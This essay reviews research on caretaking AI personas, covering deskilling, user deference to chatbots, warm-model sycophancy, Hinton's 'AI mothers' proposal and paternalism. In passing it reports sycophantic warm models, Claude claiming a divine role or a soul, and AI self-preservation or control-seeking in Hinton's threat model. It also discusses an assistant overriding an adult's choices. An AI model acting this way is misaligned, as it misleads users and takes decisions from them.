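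The researchers assigned individuals this time, so the result is better evidence of cause than the comparison of two floors. Encouragement is also a form of warmth, but it still leaves you to find where the puzzle piece goes. If the helper puts the piece in for you, you lose the practice and may also conclude that she thinks you can't do it. Avorn and Langer's experiment can't show which of these effects mattered more. It also covered only one small task over a short period, so it doesn't show that residents became less able to dress or feed themselves.

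The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues spent years recording how staff and residents interacted during those everyday tasks in care homes in the United States and Germany. Staff usually helped residents who waited for help with dressing or washing, and gave them some attention and conversation, but mostly took no notice of residents who managed alone. Baltes called the first response a "dependency-support script". Staff helped because it was quicker and because they thought it was part of good care, not because they wanted to make anyone helpless.

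In *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age* (1996), Baltes also argued that such dependence is not simply a loss of control. A resident who has learned that struggling with a cardigan brings company has found one of the few reliable ways to get it. When Baltes and her colleagues later trained staff to support independence, residents did more for themselves, so frailty alone is unlikely to explain how much help they had been accepting.

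On this account, warmth can encourage dependence if it arrives only when a person asks for help. A chat assistant may repeat this pattern without anyone intending it, because it normally responds only when a user writes to it. Users get an immediate, friendly reply when they ask for help but none when they work out a problem alone. But an assistant is available at any hour for a conversation about nothing in particular, so a lonely user doesn't need to appear helpless to get its attention.

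### Overprotective parents

Parents can also do too much for their adult children. This is commonly called "helicopter parenting", and it includes solving a student's problems with a university or making decisions that people of that age normally make themselves. *Parenting in Overdrive* (McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues, 2024) combined the results of about 50 studies of young adults. Those with more overprotective parents tended to have less confidence in their own abilities, poorer self-control, more difficulty adjusting to academic life, and more symptoms such as anxiety and depression.

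The associations were modest, and they don't establish that the parenting caused the problems. Most of the studies were surveys that measured everything at one time, often by asking young people about both their parents and themselves. An anxious student may describe her parents as more intrusive than they are, and parents may step in because their child is already struggling.

This is one of the few areas where researchers have looked at warmth separately. *Is Hovering Smothering or Loving?* (Larry Nelson and colleagues, 2015) found that overprotective parenting was associated with lower self-worth and more risky behaviour among students whose parents showed little warmth, but not among those whose parents were warm. Warmth may therefore protect people from some of the effects of control, which is more encouraging for a caring persona than the nursing-home results are. However, the finding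 is correlational, and a student might have high self-worth without being competent at practical tasks such as renewing a prescription.

### AI help and later performance without it

Several recent experiments have tested whether people do worse after an AI has helped them. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of problems, then took it away without warning for the last three. A control group had no AI. Participants could skip a problem at any time and faced no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

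| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without AI throughout | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. As a result, the control group lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only six of 191. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Still, 10 to 15 minutes of help lowered performance in all three experiments.

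Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After seeing an AI solve problems in seconds, they may find working unaided slow and tiresome. They may also have missed the chance to learn that they could solve the problems themselves. The second explanation fits the results of Avorn and Langer's puzzle experiment well, though neither experiment tested it. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at having just lost a useful tool, and would have recovered by the next day.

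Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a longer-term study by André Barcaui, in which 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to an AI tutor improved students' practice marks by 48%, but those students did 17% worse than others in an exam without it.

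Those students were still learning the skill, so the AI may have prevented them from acquiring it. An adult like Mr Hale, who has run his own affairs for 50 years, would have to lose skills he already has, and there is less evidence that this happens. Riva and colleagues cite a study of experienced doctors looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found them in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes over the same months may explain the drop. The system also marked images instead of conversing.

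### When help leaves people more capable

AI help doesn't always do this harm. In one study that Riva and colleagues review, undergraduates who used ordinary generative AI scored higher on tests they took without it, and the gain remained a week later. Customer-support workers kept part of their improvement when their AI system went down. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites another experiment that found no later loss of skill. It also warns that the short experiments in mathematics, reading and programming do not by themselves establish a lasting loss.

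The harm seems to depend largely on whether the AI does the part of the task that people need to practise. In the high-school experiment, a version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions avoided most of the harm. Among Liu and colleagues' participants, those who used the AI mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group, who never had it. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the 37 who reported not using it solved 89%, well above the control group. This suggests that more capable or determined people asked for less help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. People who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but they may have asked because they found the puzzles harder.

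*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using random assignment to change how people used the AI. Its 704 participants practised fractions and then took a test alone. Most had an assistant that offered guidance and gave a full answer only on request. Between problems, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what it meant for their learning. This feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of success on the test by about half. Awarding extra points for working with less help had no detectable effect on either.

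The feedback left the decision with the user, which is an advantage over withholding answers. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that refusing to give answers can discourage weaker learners and make them rely on the system more. For adults, a refusal "for your own good" would also be parental. A message such as "You've asked me to check your tablets every day this week. Would you like to try it yourself first tomorrow?" has a better chance of working. However, Maier and colleagues tested fractions rather than medicines, and nobody has compared how people take such a message from a tool, a nurse and a parent.

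People may need that kind of feedback because they are poor judges of how help has affected them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who had worked with an AI did not do reliably better once they had to work alone, yet they rated their success in that round higher than people who had never had help rated theirs. Maier and colleagues note that the high-school students also did not notice that their performance had dropped. An adult could therefore truly feel in control with a caretaking assistant and still overestimate how well he would manage without it.

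### Applying this to a caretaking persona

The strongest link between the care-home research and the AI experiments is that doing a task for people can make them perform worse. Residents did worse after another person had worked on their puzzle, and people did worse at fractions after a chatbot had supplied answers. The assistants in the AI experiments had no caretaking persona, so a plain tool can produce this effect. A persona would add to it only if it led people to hand over more of their work. This could happen if people find it more natural to ask a kindly nurse persona than plain software to check something, or if the persona offers help before they ask.

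Other parts of the care-home research apply less well to apps. Residents depended on the staff for meals, washing and company, and couldn't easily leave. Mr Hale can close an app and has the rest of his day to himself. Parents have had decades of influence over their children and often pay their bills. An app has no such history and doesn't pay the user's bills, although it may be present at far more moments of the day than a nurse or a parent.

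Some skills may also be worth losing. If Mr Hale's memory is failing, he gains little from practising remembering to take his tablets at eight o'clock, and a reliable reminder may let him go on living alone. It would be worse for him to forget what each tablet is for, or to stop noticing that one of them makes him dizzy, because he would need that knowledge to question a wrong instruction. The virtual nurse in Boston gave one patient that kind of knowledge, which he could not have got from "Take it now, sweetheart".

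## How people give chat assistants authority over personal decisions

Users can give an assistant authority that its designer never meant it to have. General chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT don't normally claim to be a nurse or parent, yet some people ask them for permission to sleep, and others let them decide whether to end a relationship. These cases give some idea of how much influence an assistant has without a designed caretaking persona.

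### "You know better than me"

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models, rather than the researchers, read the conversations. One model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. The researchers then used AI to group similar conversations and summarise each group. On a test set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient standard for scales with only four levels.

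One of the scales measured authority projection, a user's treatment of an AI as an authority whose judgment ranks above the user's own.

| Level | How the user treats the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer, disagreeing freely | None given |
| Mild | Occasionally as an authority on a particular subject | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgment than the user | "you know better than me" |
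| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority to obey | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

If Mr Hale tells an assistant that it is the expert on drug interactions, his deference is at the mild level, and he may well be right. It reaches the moderate level if he regularly asks the assistant how to run his life because he believes it knows better than he does.

Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 conversations into five groups according to the role the user gave the AI. In the largest group, users treated it as an expert, mentor or adviser, sometimes with a title such as "Sensei", and asked about careers, relationships and other life decisions. The classifier included the next group by mistake, since these users had placed themselves above the AI, for instance by making it call them "Master". In the other three groups, users treated the AI as an owner or master, a god or spiritual guide,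 or a parent or partner.

The parent-or-partner group came last. Its members called the AI "Daddy", "Mommy" or "husband", and called themselves things like "little one" or "your daughter". They asked for its permission and guidance on daily activities, health decisions and their emotions. Some were submissive throughout, while others sometimes reasoned for themselves. It is unclear how many wanted a parental figure, because the group also includes partners and "Daddy" can be a sexual title. In another summary, "Daddy" appears next to "mistress" and "owner", among requests for punishment.

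Some of these users may also have been playing, since the summaries mention creative role play. In 15 to 20 cases, the phrase "Problem solved, my master" simply appeared in computer code or in the AI's own replies. But the assistant did not always decline such roles, and in one set of conversations about spiritual matters it frequently presented itself as a divine guide, accepted titles such as "goddess" or "mother", or claimed to have a soul.

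The expert role is the most relevant to a nurse persona, because a nurse's authority also rests on knowledge. If users who defer to an AI mostly see it as an expert, a nurse persona may fit their expectations better than a parental one. But those users treated Claude as an expert without a uniform or title to prompt them, so the persona might add little.

### Authority and signs of harm

Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, noting that some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values, and they called this disempowerment potential. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. In around 50 conversations, users had sent a message, often to a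 partner or relative, that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it, and one typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition".

Disempowerment potential and signs of actual harm were both generally more common where authority projection was more severe. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, authority projection and emotional attachment were more strongly linked to actual harm than the user's vulnerability or dependence was.

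About one conversation in 2,100 suggested that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 suggested that a user had acted against their values. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Severe authority projection was much rarer than severe vulnerability, which appeared in about one conversation in 300. But personal subjects carried more risk than average. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and less than 1% for software development.

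In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval was below average when an interaction showed signs that the user had acted against their values, probably because those signs often included regret. A company that trained an assistant only on such ratings might teach it to take over users' decisions. But the ratings cover all kinds of disempowerment potential together, so they don't show that people prefer an assistant they treat as an authority.

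The study can't establish that a persona makes people defer, because users chose titles such as "Mommy" themselves and may already have wanted to be told what to do. The scale also includes deference in its criteria, rating a user who regularly says "you know better than me" as moderate, so it isn't surprising that users at that level hand over decisions.

The evidence linking authority to harm also has weaknesses. The same model rated both from the same transcripts, so one judgment could have influenced the other. People who see Claude as a master or a parent may also be more likely to return and say that its advice went badly, which would make harm easier to detect among them. The researchers looked at one conversation at a time, so they could not follow anyone from a first question to later dependence.

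### Asking for an answer

People can hand a decision to an AI without calling it anything special, so *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looks at the questions they ask. It studies "oracle use", which means asking an AI to answer a subjective personal question rather than help the user reach their own answer. An oracle question may ask the AI to interpret a situation, judge whether something is right, choose what to do or write a personal message. "What should my fitness goals be?" is an oracle question, but asking for ways to identify fitness goals is not, because the user still has to choose.

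The researchers used an AI classifier to label questions in two public collections of chats. More than 90% of the questions about understanding or judging a situation were oracle questions, compared with roughly half of the requests about what to do or write. The first figure may reflect how people ordinarily speak as much as how they treat AI. Someone who shows a friend a text message is also more likely to ask "Is she upset?" than to ask for a list of possible interpretations.

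Cheng and colleagues also recruited 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude, who ran their own chat histories through the classifier and shared the labels. The labels covered 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The proportion of oracle questions rose steadily over that period, particularly those in which users asked the AI to make a decision or interpret something. The models improved over the same years, so the increase may partly reflect better answers. The group was also small, and it was unusual because the researchers had selected people who regularly used AI for personal matters.

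Only 12 of the 52 people correctly identified the role they gave the AI most often, and the group generally underestimated how often they used it as an oracle. After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to, and 19 said they intended to rely on it less as an oracle. One asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" Others were content, and seven said they wanted to use AI more.

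### An AI or a stranger

Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment with 520 American adults to test whether people ask an AI for more verdicts than they would ask a person. Each participant chose a work or relationship decision they were unsure about and discussed it for six to eight turns. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to another participant. Everyone was in fact talking to an AI, which posed as a human for the second group, with varied delays to make it more believable.

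| | Talking to an AI | Talking to a supposed human |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that were oracle questions | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| Messages asking for a decision | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| People who sent at least one oracle question | 65.4% | 51.2% |

People were therefore more willing to ask for a verdict when they thought they were talking to an AI. But the supposed human was a stranger who had signed up for the same study, and participants had no special reason to trust a stranger's judgment. Participants might have asked a friend or a nurse as many oracle questions as they asked the AI. The two partners may also have written differently, because only one was pretending to be a person. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the gap.

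The experiment also provides some evidence that people who see AI as warmer are more likely to send it oracle questions. Before the conversation, participants in the AI group gave a metaphor for AI, and a classifier scored its warmth from 1 to 5. Each one-standard-deviation increase in warmth was associated with 55% higher odds of sending at least one oracle question (odds ratio 1.55, 95% CI 1.18 to 2.04). This is equivalent to the difference between a 65% chance of sending one and a chance of about 75%.

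The link between seeing AI as warm and deferring to it matters for caretaking personas because it doesn't depend on the AI claiming to be in charge. However, it is only a correlation, and it concerns people's existing view of AI, not how the assistant behaved. People who have had good experiences with AI may both describe it as warm and trust it with decisions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people use AI as an oracle because they see it as both competent and warm. A good caretaker, such as a nurse, also has both qualities, but the experiment did not vary either one. It counted what people asked and did not check whether they took the advice.

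### Assistants that flatter and assistants that argue

An assistant's behaviour can also change how people use it. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week study in which 1,015 Americans were randomly assigned to have regular conversations with one of three chatbots. One flattered users by affirming their views, one challenged them, and a balanced one did neither. Because of the random assignment, the study gives better evidence of cause than the metaphors do.

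Oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% of messages to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% for the balanced one. The difference was about one message in a hundred, but it was statistically significant. Over the three weeks, people increasingly asked the flattering chatbot to interpret their lives and the challenging one to judge what was right. The overall increase in oracle use was statistically significant only with the flattering chatbot, but the upward trends with the other two were only slightly weaker, so this is weak evidence that flattery makes people more dependent over time.

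The similar totals for flattery and challenge are more informative. They suggest that people ask for more verdicts when an assistant readily takes sides, whether or not it takes theirs. Doting and stern parents both have opinions about what their child should do, so either kind of parental persona might have this effect. If so, making the persona blunter would not be enough to prevent deference. However, neither chatbot had a caretaking role, so an assistant without a parental persona could have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues had some success in making models' answers less like authoritative pronouncements, so this behaviour can be changed.

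### Whether people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,302 British adults who each had one 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

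People followed the advice even though the researchers had told them it came from an AI and should be treated with caution. More than 60% reported following high-stakes advice, with stakes judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested action would be. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, so they were not just doing what they had already planned.

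Their trust was not necessarily misplaced. The researchers checked every reply and replaced any that seemed harmful, and only about 0.09% potentially contained harmful advice. The study's main weakness is that participants reported their own behaviour. Some may have exaggerated to please the researchers, and "following" career advice could mean anything from resigning to updating a CV. The control group's 59.5% is a reason for caution, because it suggests that many people will say they followed an AI's advice after an ordinary chat about a hobby.

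Following advice about a personal problem did not make people better off than the control group, who discussed hobbies. Those who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported greater improvements in well-being, whether the advice was about a personal problem or a hobby. Acting on any suggestion may be good for people, or those who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

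GPT-4o had no caretaking role in this study, yet three-quarters of people said they followed its advice, so a nurse persona could have persuaded at most the remaining quarter. The experiment also varied whether the model had personal details about participants, as nurses and parents usually do. With those details, 77.7% reported following the advice, compared with 73.6% without them. The effect was small, and the details may simply have made the advice more suitable. Instructing the model to give more actionable advice had no reliable effect on whether people followed it.

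### Five days of advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied what happens when people keep returning for advice. They had 992 people discuss relationships with one of three chatbots on five consecutive days. The first chatbot kept no information about its user from one day to the next, the second received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

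With all three chatbots, people gradually became more willing to accept advice, felt closer to the chatbot, and rated it as more competent and useful. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. They also became more accepting of people seeking care and friendship from chatbots. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it is hard to know how much of this came from the conversations and how much from answering the same questions every day. Still, the results suggest that familiarity may give an assistant influence even if its role stays the same.

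Personal knowledge seemed to have the opposite effect from the one Luettgau and colleagues found. After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised chatbot than from the plain one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may have been reactance, since a chatbot that seems to know you before you have got to know it can feel presumptuous. But people also resisted advice from the chatbot with a memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the cause may be the instructions both personalised chatbots received about tailoring their replies. A chatbot that acts familiar may put people off even when it knows nothing about them, much as some hospital patients dislike being called "sweetheart" by a nurse they have just met.

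The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day. A caretaking persona could likewise irritate people at first and then come to seem normal. A single-session test would miss the second stage.

The study also included a small behavioural test on the last day. Participants had to list unusual uses for a household object with help from the AI, which made some impossible suggestions. Those who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than those who had used the plain one. The groups also did not differ in self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope with difficulties. Personalisation did not seem to make people less critical or less confident, at least over five days.

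### Training a model to be warm

Warmth can also make advice worse. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to give warmer replies and compared each with its original. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and accuracy suffered especially when users expressed vulnerability. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. A warm medication assistant might therefore agree when Mr Hale wrongly insists that he has already taken his tablet.

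The problem seems to come from warmth in particular, rather than from changes of tone in general. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) also gives results for colder models. The colder version of one Llama model answered 85% of the basic questions correctly, compared with 78% for the original. A second model did about equally well in its colder and original versions.

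The same results hint that the affectionate side of a caretaking role reduces accuracy more than the hierarchical side. When users stated a mistaken belief, the original Llama model was right 72% of the time. This fell to 68% when the user also expressed closeness, but hardly changed when the message implied that one party ranked above the other. These differences are small and come from a single model.

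Ibrahim and colleagues tested models but not the people who use them. Together with Cheng and colleagues' finding about metaphors, their result raises the worrying possibility that warmth could lead people to hand over more of their decisions to an assistant that has become worse at making them. Nobody has shown both effects in one experiment. Instructing an existing model to act as a nurse may also reduce its accuracy less than retraining it to be warm.

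Researchers can vary how strongly a model seeks a relationship with its user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did this by adjusting a Llama model's internal activity. The study randomly assigned people to one of five settings and had them discuss either their well-being or British politics. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, relationship-seeking had some effects on attachment, and when an AI remembered people, they were more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool. The same method could show whether a little warmth affects deference differently from a lot, although it would test only the warmth of a caretaking persona.

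### Giving a health chatbot a family member's or doctor's voice

Few if any experiments appear to have randomly given a chatbot a parental, nursing or mentoring role and then measured whether people took its advice. Hwang, Baek and colleagues (2021) came close in a small South Korean study, *Applying the Persona of User's Family Member and the Doctor*. They built three health chatbots for people with metabolic syndrome, a group of conditions that raises the risk of heart disease and diabetes. One chatbot imitated a member of the user's family, another the user's doctor, and the third was neutral.

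Eleven people aged 19 to 60 tried three chatbots that sent them messages about diet, exercise, medication, alcohol and smoking. One was neutral, and the others imitated a doctor and a relative of the user. The family chatbot copied the style of a real conversation of at least 100 turns between the user and the relative, and it had the relative's photograph and a name such as "my daughter" or "my mom". For the doctor chatbot, the doctor rewrote the neutral chatbot's sentences in his own style.

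Participants felt closest to the family chatbot and trusted the doctor chatbot most, and they found both more acceptable than the neutral one. Acceptance was associated with closeness for the family chatbot and with trust for the doctor chatbot. One participant said a chatbot imitating her daughter was "less annoying than any others" because she loved her daughter. Another had more faith in the doctor chatbot, even though they thought the basic content of all three was the same.

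This study offers some of the most direct evidence that warmth and authority can each make a health chatbot more welcome, and that they do so in different ways, but the evidence is very weak. The study had only eleven participants, and the statistical analysis appears to have treated their 33 sets of ratings as if they came from 33 different people. One of the chatbots also had their daughter's face, so participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

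The family chatbot also differed from a parental persona. The relatives whom participants mentioned in interviews were a daughter, a son and a sister. An adult daughter who nags her father about his tablets cares about him, but she doesn't have a parent's authority over him. The chatbot also drew on a real relationship, which an invented "mother" could not do. Hwang and colleagues warn that the effect may depend on how the user gets on with the real person.

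*Collective Voice* (2025) describes two mentor chatbots for people recovering from eating disorders, only one of which claimed to have recovered from an eating disorder itself. The researchers asked participants whether the mentor role had influenced how they saw the chatbot's guidance, and whether its invented experiences affected their trust. Because both chatbots were mentors, comparing them can show the effect of the recovery story but not of the mentor role. The study of the virtual nurse in Boston had the same limitation.

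Hwang and colleagues varied the chatbots' role, but they reported only how people felt about the chatbots, not whether anyone ate differently, drank less or took a tablet because of a message. A father may find reminders in his daughter's voice less annoying and still not take his tablet.

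## Whether an AI should ever stand to an adult as a parent does

Giving an AI assistant a parental voice might still be wrong even if it persuaded more people to take their tablets. A man might eat more vegetables if a neighbour inspected his plate every evening, but he could still reasonably tell the neighbour to stop. The best-known proposal for a parental AI, however, comes from a scientist who is worried about human extinction rather than everyday health.

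### Hinton's "AI mothers"

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts". *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He thinks people should not try to dominate such systems. The only case he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He argued that an AI with a mother's concern for people would protect them, and that most such AIs wouldn't want to lose that concern because they wouldn't want people to die.

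Hinton repeated the idea in 2026. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* describes a talk in Toronto in which he said AIs should care more about people than about themselves. According to one of his slides, they should want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". He also said that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that in October he again contrasted a mother with an obedient assistant.

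All of this concerns the motives of systems far more intelligent than people. Hinton said such systems must "still care about us", a remark recorded in Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI*. Earp and colleagues distinguish caring about someone, which means wanting their good for its own sake, from caring behaviour, which meets their needs whatever the motive. Hinton wants AI to care about people, whereas a caretaking persona only makes an AI sound as though it does. A medication app can call Mr Hale "sweetheart" without caring about him, and a superintelligent AI could care about him while speaking to him the way a bank clerk would. Even if an AI did care about him, that would not give it authority over him.

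One objection to Hinton's model is that parents routinely overrule their children. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides what it eats, when it bathes and where it lives. Hinton himself has sometimes appealed to a mother's authority. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes him as saying that people need AI mothers because "an assistant is someone you can fire" and "you can't fire your mother". According to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he acknowledged in September 2026 that a benevolent superintelligence would often "take control away from us because that's the way to get stuff done".

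That arrangement suits a baby, who has no considered view of how to live. It is also temporary, because part of a parent's job is to raise a child who can manage without them. People would not grow up to match a superintelligence, so Hinton's AI mothers might keep humanity safe without leaving it in charge. He may think that is worth accepting if the alternative is extinction, but a company choosing a voice for a pill reminder does not face that choice.

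### The biology of care and the stereotype of the mother

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects, in Boran's summary, that a machine can at best simulate caring because computers lack the chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms on which a human mother's instincts depend. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard but argues that biochemistry is only part of the problem. Simulated emotions are often strategic, while a mother's care for her child doesn't depend on what she gets in return.

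Thagard's point counts more against an AI with a mother's feelings than against one that reliably protects people, which is what Hinton needs. A lifeguard can be reliable without loving the swimmers. The harder problem, which Hinton himself has raised, is whether training can make an AI that reliable. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), he questioned whether a protective disposition would last in a system that can rewrite its own code. A caring AI might keep its concern for people, just as a loving mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her child. But this only helps if developers have instilled the right concern.

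For personas, the possibility that displays of emotion are strategic is a more pressing concern than the AI's lack of biology. A companion app might display "I worry when you don't check in" because its developer profits from daily visits, and a lonely user could easily take the message as affection.

Boran's main objection is that the metaphor is sexist, whatever Hinton intended, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Boran also thinks it draws attention away from the small, privileged group who build AI and from the need for governance that holds them accountable. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether a maternal instinct exists at all, but notes that Hinton also mentioned the social pressure on mothers to look after their children.

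Talking about parents or carers instead of mothers would answer part of this objection. In *Presidential Column*, Gopnik suggests that people who want to align a robot's goals with human ones should learn from those who raise children, including grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers. That comparison also reverses Hinton's roles, making people the carers and AI the child. But changing the wording wouldn't address the objection about control, because a father can overrule a child as easily as a mother can.

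### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good, without consent. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) and Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) shaped much of the modern debate about when it is justified. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice is not voluntary enough to count as the person's own, for instance because she is drunk, confused or misinformed, or when it is needed briefly to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism also allows interference with a sober, informed choice. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism and accepted soft paternalism, though he doubted that the soft kind was really paternalism.

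Suppose Ruth, who is 41, tells her assistant, "Be my strict dad about drinking. No more than two glasses on a Saturday, whatever I say later." The assistant handles her grocery orders and can send messages to her sister. If we set aside for now that Ruth asked for this, the two views would allow the assistant to do different things.

| What happens | Soft paternalism allows the assistant to | Hard paternalism could also allow it to |
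|---|---|---|
| Ruth orders wine, unaware that her new tablets react badly with alcohol | Pause the order, tell her, and let her decide | Cancel the order even if she still wants it |
| Ruth is drunk at one in the morning and orders two more bottles | Hold the order until she is sober | Block alcohol orders for the rest of the month |
| Ruth is sober and decides to have four glasses at a wedding | Do nothing to stop her | Ask her sister to keep her away from the bar |

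In experiments, people condemned a robot nurse more than a human one for forcing medicine on a patient, which suggests that many people would find hard paternalism especially objectionable from a machine.

An assistant that can only talk has less scope to interfere. If it says, "That's your third glass, Ruth. Put it down," it is being bossy, but Ruth can still drink the wine. It would interfere with her choice if it lied, say by telling her the shop had run out of wine, or if it made her feel so guilty that she gave in just to end the conversation. An assistant that controls her shopping can interfere without using a parental tone. Cancelling her wine order would limit her freedom more than a scolding would, even if the assistant told her about it politely.

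### Consent given in advance

Ruth asked for a strict father, and Dworkin argued that it can be rational to agree to restraints in advance. He discussed Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. If Ruth's consent still holds on Saturday night, stopping her third glass may not be paternalism, because paternalism means interfering without consent.

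Gamblers make similar arrangements. They can ask the British scheme GAMSTOP to block them from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and it does not lift the block early if they change their minds.

Manzini and colleagues set out the usual conditions for valid consent, which medical ethicists developed partly in response to paternalistic doctors. A person must be capable of making the decision, make it voluntarily and know the relevant facts. Ruth was sober when she gave the instruction, so she was presumably capable of deciding. Her consent would be doubtful if her husband had pressured her, or if she had expected only a few stern remarks and the assistant then reported her to her sister.

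Even valid consent covers only what the person agreed to. Odysseus knew which temptation he was facing, and his crew could untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens, but "Be my strict dad" doesn't specify what the assistant may do or when it should stop. Suppose Ruth says on a Tuesday morning, sober, that she wants to drink at the wedding after all. Her earlier "Whatever I say later" was probably a precaution against what she might say after two glasses of wine, and it would be odd to treat it as permission to ignore every later decision she makes about alcohol.

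A narrower request would be easier to follow. Ruth could say, "Until the end of January, hold any alcohol order I place after nine at night until the next morning." The assistant would then have good reason to hold an order she placed at midnight, even if she argued. She could require a day's notice to cancel the arrangement, so that she couldn't cancel it on impulse. Advance consent can justify a specific restraint like this, but it is a poor basis for general parental authority.

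Dworkin also described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see they were wise. Parents of small children often have to make that bet, because a child can't yet weigh a sweet today against a filling next year. Ruth already has her own view of what a glass of wine is worth to her. If she later regrets what her assistant made her do, only she is worse off.

### Whether an AI can fill the role

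Even if Ruth consents, an AI may be unable to do what the role requires. Earp and colleagues include having a stake in the outcome and taking responsibility among the conditions for deference that serves both sides, and an AI may meet neither. They assume that an AI has no welfare at stake, though its provider usually has money at stake.

One adult's authority over another usually has limits. Earp and colleagues point out that a commander can give a soldier orders on the battlefield but can't tell her how long to play video games when she is off duty. A parent's authority over a small child covers nearly everything, which makes it a bad model for a relationship with an adult.

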